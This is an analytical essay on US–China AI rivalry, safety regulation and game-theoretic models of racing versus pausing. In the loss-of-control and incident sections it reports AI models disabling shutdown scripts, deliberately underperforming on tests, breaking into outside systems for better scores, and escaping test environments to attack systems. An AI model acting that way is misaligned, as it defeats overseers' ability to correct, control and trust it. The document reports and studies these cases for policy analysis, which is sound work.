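Both governments say people should control the use of force, and both militaries want more autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's 2023 policy, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording allows weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve the weapons. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter.

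China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In 2022, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a drone swarm with an off switch would be allowed. The Chinese army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, and Reuters found about a dozen army procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

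Chinese officials also warn about an AI arms race. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation. In the Qiushi essay, 青原 wrote that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and that a software error could quickly escalate a conflict. Yet neither China nor the United States signed a declaration on military AI that 35 countries supported at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, a commitment that Thorbecke calls "the lowest imaginable bar".

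Civilian safety rules do little to limit military AI. China's generative AI rules apply to services for the public, and California's AI law does not limit how the US military fights. A state could regulate its chatbots strictly and still deploy highly autonomous weapons.

### Loss of control

Chinese guidance on loss of control has become more specific every year. The first framework, from September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". It also proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers for extreme situations.

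By 2026, TC260's Framework 3.0 was also citing industry reports of models that had disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately done badly in tests and broken into outside systems to get better scores. TC260 writes that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether it will develop beyond their ability to predict and control it.

In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In the Qiushi essay that November, 青原 wrote that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warned that AI could develop goals humans did not intend during an intelligence explosion, and might even threaten human survival.

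According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international rulemaking and American export controls. 青原 does not call for slower development, and recommends that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

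Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was written mainly for a Chinese audience, rather than as diplomacy for foreigners. Its drafters released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week instead of at the UN a week later, and officials had already begun turning the first version into national standards. The government released Framework 3.0 at the same event in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

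These frameworks are guidance, and developers don't need to satisfy them before training a model. Framework 3.0 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". In May 2026, regulators issued more specific guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China's Supreme People's Court has taken the position that a company offering generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but in its commentary the court expects more care from companies as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

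In November 2026, Chinese officials announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. The legislation's effect on the risk of humans losing control of AI will depend on whether it requires tests for dangerous autonomy during training and internal use, when censorship rules do little to help. China could introduce such tests quickly because it already makes companies test their chatbots' political answers.

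President Trump takes a very different public position. On 26 September 2026, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared predictions of AI catastrophe to warnings about global warming, which he calls a hoax. He justified this by saying that critics wanted to stop American progress while the country was ahead of China (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*).

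The administration's written policy is less dismissive. The White House's Action Plan recommends research into how AI systems reach decisions and how people can control them, because the armed forces cannot rely on systems they don't understand. It does not say developers should stop if they fail to control a model. Some officials also doubt that the danger is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

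### What companies publish and what goes wrong

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that links dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer is supposed to add protections before releasing it. Anthropic added such protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold in its framework. The companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and they can rewrite their frameworks.

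Chinese companies have published much less about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found safety test results for 31 of them (3.6 percent), only nine of which had results by the day of release. Companies could have run tests without publishing them. With nearly 100 releases per company, the total must include many minor versions, so 3.6 percent probably understates how often companies publish results for their most important models.

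That began to change in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outside evaluators, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. DeepSeek then published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of the abilities an AI would need to escape control.

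Companies in the same country can differ on safety as much as companies in different countries. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI got grades in the D range, as did the three Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. No company got better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The grades depend heavily on published documents, which favours companies that write a lot about safety.

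Models from both countries have been involved in safety incidents. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. About 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. MiniMax reported that M4 could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own systems. The number of known incidents cannot show which country's models are safer, because companies that look harder for escapes and publish what they find will appear to have more.

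### The European Union's rules

Unlike the United States and China, the European Union has a binding law that covers catastrophic risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from these models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. A code of practice names four of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

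American and Chinese companies must follow the EU's AI Act to sell their models in the EU. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and it would not necessarily cover an American or Chinese laboratory that kept its best model for itself.

### What researchers and the public think

Leading scientists in both countries take loss of control seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about human extinction in 2023, as did Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Such scientists matter in China because policy ideas do not all come from Xi, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* emphasises.

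Polls show that people in China are much more positive about AI than people in the United States. In 2024, Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed that they do, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and wealthy than China's population as a whole. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

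Americans are more worried about AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That spring, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible. About 80 percent chose the rules, so Trump's position on "brakes" does not reflect the majority view in that poll.

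None of these questions measured how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Someone who expects AI to improve shopping and health care could still want strict controls on superintelligence, so the Chinese result cannot show that people in China would support a dangerous race.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's government is mainly trying to put AI to use, while several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. Most disagreements about whether "China" is racing come from treating the government and the companies as one actor. People also mean different things by "racing". Here, a country working hard on advanced AI is racing only if it gives up safety, openness or agreement to get there first.

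People who think China is mainly deploying AI point to its spending and official plans. A serious state effort to reach AGI would probably need to pool the country's computing power in one project, and the government has not done this. According to Transformer, Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and robots. Some prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, think true AGI will need a body, so they do not expect larger language models to be enough.

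Rendall and colleagues likewise concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". An introduction to the Chinese scholar Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* describes the American pursuit of superintelligence as "a costly and risky bet". On this view, China is following a different strategy and would have little reason to panic over a few months' delay at the frontier.

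Most of the evidence for a race comes from the companies. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who thinks Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called for international cooperation on the safety of self-improving AI, even though his company plans to build it.

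Beijing has also rejected a slowdown on American terms. After Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September 2026, The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability". A government could refuse an agreement that would keep it in second place without racing to superintelligence, but its refusal gives American supporters of a race an argument.

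China's shortage of chips makes the evidence harder to interpret. A government that didn't believe in superintelligence would concentrate on efficient models and wide use, but so might one that did believe in it and was waiting for more chips. Observers could learn more from what Beijing does when chips become plentiful. If it gave most of them to one or two laboratories, told them to stop publishing and let them skip safety reviews, the evidence that it was racing to build superintelligence would be much stronger. There is little sign of this so far, and the recent caution about releasing model weights could come from fear of misuse as easily as from secrecy.

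### Why a political system is a poor guide to risk

A country's political system alone seems an unreliable guide to how much risk its government will take with AI, though many people judge by whether it is a democracy. In China's case, the political system supports plausible arguments in both directions. Some expect China to be reckless because its leaders do not answer to voters, while Thorbecke argues that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let AI operate unchecked.

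Each country has also changed how much risk it tolerates without changing its political system. China spent almost three years suppressing Covid-19 despite the severe economic and social disruption this caused, then dropped most restrictions within weeks in December 2022. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

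Political systems probably affect whether leaders hear about a danger more than how much danger they will accept. Even a leader determined to keep control of AI can lose it if nobody reports the first failures. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory might similarly hesitate to report that a celebrated model had escaped its test environment. California law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but American companies also have investors who would rather not hear bad news.

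Decisions about particular models are better evidence of how much risk a country accepts. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview and MiniMax held back parts of M4, both companies gave up some customers to reduce the risk of misuse. But each company had already built its model and could keep using it, so neither decision shows that a company or government would stop before creating an AI it might not be able to control.

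## How fear of a rival's victory changes the risk a state will accept

A government might knowingly risk losing control of its own AI because it fears a rival's victory more. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. On these figures, the United States should go ahead, as it should with any chance of losing control below 20 percent.

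Suppose instead that the same government thought Chinese domination only a quarter as bad as extinction, and trusted China to keep control of its AI. Leaving aside the benefits of success, it should then accept a risk of no more than 5 percent. People's values can differ at least that much. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

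Each government's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. To account for this, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Their models show how a state's values and its rival's choices together determine how much risk the state will take, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

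### How two rivals choose their level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

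Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When a second number, μ, is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They choose the same s and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

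s = μ / (2e)

Both teams choose complete safety if μ is at least 2e, where e is the level of enmity between them. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e). When μ = 1, the risk is 50 percent at an enmity of 1, 33 percent at 0.75, and zero at 0.5.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

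If both teams' capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. Let s be the leader's safety level and e the share of a safe outcome's value that a team loses if its rival wins. The follower can catch up by setting its safety Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the follower will reduce its safety to win if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader prevents this by choosing s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. If the teams are equally capable, a team has to give up all its precautions to stay ahead.

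The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to several cases and gives the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
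| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity usually makes the race safer and never makes it more dangerous. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

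The effect of knowing more about a rival is less predictable. When μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent, but when μ is 2 it raises the risk from 19 to 23 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak, but if capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the two are close, however capable they are. A state that spies on its rival and finds the race closer than it thought might therefore become more reckless.

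Nobody knows the real value of μ for AI, so these percentages are not estimates of the risk from a race between the United States and China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team at maximum enmity also cannot rate a disaster as worse than a rival's victory, and teams cannot agree with each other to wait.

### When luck plays a part

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

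1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety adds more to the chance of winning. For the same reason, believing that a small lead in AI will decide the outcome could be harmful even if the belief is false.

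Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became the riskier of the two when m, the measure of decisiveness, reached about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces risk on balance, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety.

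Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. Uncertainty had a similar effect. Nobody could check Soviet boasts about missiles, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Both examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the rushed satellite launch put few people in danger.

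Two of their extensions matter more for AI. In one, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as it could if a laboratory in second place lost control of its own system. The risk then rises, because each state's precautions protect it less from the other's mistakes. In the other, states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that fears disaster takes more risk against a less fearful rival than against an equally fearful one. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to democracies facing autocracies, which assumes that democracies fear disaster more, but the same would hold for any cautious state facing one it considered reckless.

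### Laggards and safety research

A real state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

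In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when it is neck and neck and capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues found that the danger of a close race depends on enmity and on what the laggard can do. If the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a laggard that hates the thought of losing will gamble at once on technology that is just good enough to win. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can reach the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that laggards take more risks.

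American chip controls may reduce the risk if they hold Chinese laboratories so far back that Beijing sees no chance of winning. But if they leave China several months behind and convinced that losing would be a disaster, they may produce the kind of laggard that Stafford and colleagues fear. A leader could also persuade a laggard to hold back. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, such a pact works only for certain gaps between the two.

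Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster, because making a powerful technology somewhat safer may persuade a state to use it when it would otherwise have waited. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states avoid it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is only about 4 percent. If researchers lower the chance of disaster per use to 16 percent, both states use the most powerful version at once, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements would then lower the risk again. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium. The effect is weaker when enmity is high, because hostile states would use the dangerous version anyway.

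### A game of racing or pausing

A simpler game shows when two states could both hold back. The states are equally capable, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause, which means going only as fast as complete safety allows. If both pause, there is no catastrophe, and each has an even chance of getting superintelligence first. If one or both race, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that races alone always gets superintelligence first, and if both race, each has an even chance.

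A state values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. W therefore measures how much the state loses if its rival comes first. In the last two columns of the table, W is 1, so a rival's safe win is worth nothing to the state.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 1 − W/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Pause | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.7 | 0.25 |
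| Pause | Race | 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| Race | Race | 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |

A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by breaking it:

1 − W/2 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C

This is the same as C ≥ W/0.3 − 1. C must be at least 2.33 if W is 1, and at least 1.33 if W is 0.7.

If a rival is already racing, a state's best choice is to race too. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent either way, so the choice doesn't depend on how terrible the catastrophe would be. If there is no catastrophe, racing raises the state's chance of winning from zero to a half. That makes racing worth an extra 0.425W on average, where W is the value of winning.

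Below the threshold, each state does better to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With C at 1, for example, a state that breaks a mutual pause raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.7. Above the threshold, each state does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, which makes it a game of trust. With C at 4, breaking a mutual pause would cut a state's payoff to 0.25.

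How much a state must trust its rival before pausing depends on the stakes. If W is 1 and C is 4, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63 percent likely to pause. If C is 9, 30 percent is enough. A state that fears catastrophe more can therefore pause with less confidence that its rival will too, but it will still race if it is sure that its rival is racing.

### The highest risk worth taking

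The threshold has a simpler form. Coming second instead of first costs a state W, and a catastrophe instead of a win costs it 1 + C. The ratio W/(1 + C) is the same thing as Armstrong and colleagues' enmity. If p is the chance that a race causes a catastrophe, a mutual pause is stable when

W/(1 + C) ≤ 2p

The 2 appears in the rule because a state that pauses still has an even chance of winning. Reversed, the rule gives the highest risk a state would accept to race against a pausing rival.

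| C | Highest acceptable risk if W = 1 | Highest acceptable risk if W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 25% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 7% |
| 9 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.35% |

When W is 1 and C is 0, a government considers a rival's victory as bad as human extinction and will accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. If it considers extinction a hundred times as bad as a rival's victory, it will accept only a 0.5 percent chance. Two governments could agree completely about the technology and still choose differently because one fears its rival more. Nobody has measured W or C for the American or Chinese leadership.

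W also depends on what a victory would let the winner do. If superintelligence has only an even chance of giving its owner the power to dominate, and losing the race otherwise does no harm, W and every figure in the table fall by half. Whether a lead would defeat nuclear deterrents therefore matters even to someone who cares only about losing control of AI. Exaggerated claims about what the winner will gain make governments willing to take more risk. A leading state can lower its rival's W by sharing the benefits of its AI, or raise it by announcing that it will use AI to change the rival's form of government.

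### Why published models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI and that both agree about the benefits and dangers. Abraham and colleagues found that countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of accelerating. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

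The game of racing or pausing divides in much the same way, so the prisoner's dilemma in the RAND paper's title describes only part of its findings. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds existential risks that build up over time and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

Supporters of racing often say that if America doesn't build AGI, China will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that expects its rival to race will also race in a game of trust. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to argue that the United States should race even if it knew China would stop, which few people argue openly.

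*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs as the game above but lets one state be ahead and lets luck affect who wins. It measures luck with σ, which is 1/m in Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms. If σ is above zero, a state that pauses can still beat one that races, and its victory prevents the catastrophe because only the winner's safety counts. A state that fears catastrophe enough should then pause even if its rival races. The table applies the paper's formulas to equal rivals with W = 1.

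| σ | Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Both race | Depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Almost 0% | C below 2.33 | C above 2.33 | Practically never |
| 0.1 | 18% | C below 1.59 | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 32% | C below 0.76 | C from 0.76 to 2.16 | C above 2.16 |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. When one state is well ahead, they find a fourth, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and σ is 0.1. Subversion then occurs when C is between about 1.35 and 3.56. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while racing gives the laggard its best chance of winning. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, a large lead doesn't remove the danger if the laggard could still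 win.

They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always builds it, and σ affects only which one. Their result therefore shows that a pause is easier when chance decides who wins the race. The possibility that superintelligence can't be built could also make states less eager to race, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

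The 15 percent risk is also their estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys covered AI in general, but the model requires only the extra risk from racing that a pause would remove, which could be much smaller. If that extra risk were 5 percent, C would have to be at least 9 for a mutual pause to be stable when W is 1 and a lone racer always wins.

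Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimate of C is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, American polls, the AI safety institutes founded since 2023, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend is less clear among governments than among scientists.

### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. They cite the danger of a preventive attack and the threat to democracy at home. They also point out that superintelligence could overwhelm every army only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. In the terms of the game, the prize W and the danger p therefore rise together.

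Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But they chose 10 and 2 to express their view that a race would be terrible even for the winner, so the illustration is not independent evidence for their conclusion.

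Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends on what happens after both sides hold back. They assume that states care above all about survival and regard domination by a rival as no better than extinction. If winning is worth 1 and both of those outcomes are worth 0, a pause that only delays the day when one state wins is worth 0.5, and each state will race unless the risk of catastrophe is at least 50 percent. If a pause instead means that neither state builds superintelligence and both stay independent, a government that wants only security might value it at 0.9, and it will hold back if the risk is at least 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman have this second kind of pause in mind, which makes their case much stronger but means that an agreement to hold back would have to last.

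### When states can watch and respond

In a real race, a government can change its decisions in response to its rival's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and more likely as the gap grows. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

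Fudenberg and Koh found that, among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not when the danger is low. Either can be stable when the danger is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. The last result differs from the game of racing or pausing, in which the best response to a rival that races is always to race. In their model, the risk depends on the most advanced system, so a company with a clear lead can reduce the risk by slowing down on its own, at least until its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

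A small increase in transparency could be worse than no increase, although a large one would help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, lets companies stop for good, but each is unsure whether the other is a reckless type that would never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they might both stop at once or both race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then rule out both stopping at once, because each company prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping at once becomes stable again.

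### Assumptions that decide the answer

The game of racing or pausing assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which is the best case for pausing. Suppose racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and pausing still carries 10 percent, perhaps because nobody learns how to control superintelligence in the extra time. If W is 1, C must then be at least 8 for a mutual pause to be stable, instead of 2.33. If pausing didn't reduce the risk at all, no value of C would make a mutual pause stable. The case for restraint therefore depends on using the extra time to reduce the risk, or on not building superintelligence.

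Racing is always the best reply to a racer partly because a catastrophe harms both states equally, so a state gains no safety by staying out of the race. If a catastrophe harmed only the state that caused it and its rival gained nothing, pausing would be the better reply once C was above about 5.7 (again with W at 1). Those assumptions might fit an accident in which a military AI destroyed its owner's bases, but they would not fit a superintelligence that escaped all human control.

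The game also assumes that both governments know the risk and each other's values. Suppose W is 1 and C is 4 for both, so that each would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. If Washington thinks the risk is 2 percent and Beijing thinks it is 15 percent, Washington will race. Beijing will expect this and race too, even though it believes the race is too dangerous. Both race because Washington is less worried, so persuading Beijing that AI is dangerous would change nothing in this example. Evidence that convinced Washington of the danger could turn the race into a game of trust.

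Most of these models treat each state as a single player, but an American or Chinese leader can pause only if they can stop several companies that are also racing one another. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a president facing an election may put the next few years ahead of the country's long-term interest. Companies may also have their own values for W and C. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second might take a risk that its government would reject. The race then has more than two players, which usually makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

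## Whether racing raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

A government deciding whether to race has to guess how much danger racing adds. Some supporters of racing think it makes catastrophe less likely, because only a country that is well ahead can slow down when something goes wrong without being overtaken. Their critics think a race uses up the time needed to make AI safe. Racing here means giving up safety, openness or agreement to be first, so a country can lead in AI without racing.

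### Spending a lead on safety

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the best-known safety argument for racing. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra work on alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) during an intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead could stop for a year to fix a problem, while one with a lead of only a month would risk losing first place if it stopped.

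Suppose the leader could build an AI too powerful to control in 42 months, and its rival could do so in 48. The leader can stop just short of building it and spend six months studying its most advanced systems before the rival catches up. The table uses invented numbers to show how this six-month window could change.

| Case | Month the leader could build it | Month the rival could build it | Months the leader can spend on safety |
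|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| The leader races and the rival's pace doesn't change | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| The leader races and the rival speeds up as much | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| The leader slows the rival down instead | 42 | 54 | 12 |

Aschenbrenner's argument works if racing doesn't change the rival's pace. Racing then doubles the time the leader has with nearly dangerous systems, when safety research is probably most useful. If the rival speeds up as much as the leader, the leader gains nothing and everyone has six months less to prepare.

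Benchmark scores have risen much faster since late 2024, but Chinese developers have stayed roughly the same number of months behind American developers. Both countries may have sped up because they used the same new methods, so this doesn't prove that China sped up because the United States did. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States can widen its lead simply by going faster.

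Slowing the rival also gives the leader a 12-month lead, and it delays when anyone else could build the dangerous system. This is the safety case for export controls on chips, which don't require the leader to hurry. But controls could also make a rival more willing to take risks or attack as it falls further behind.

In every case, the leader gets the safety benefit only if it actually stops. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

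### Whether the more careful side would set the rules

Aschenbrenner also expected the United States to use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that it isn't clear how this would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence, and the United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Finally, the plan depends on the leader being the more careful side, which is hard to establish when American and Chinese companies differ so much among themselves.

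A milder version relies on example instead of force. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

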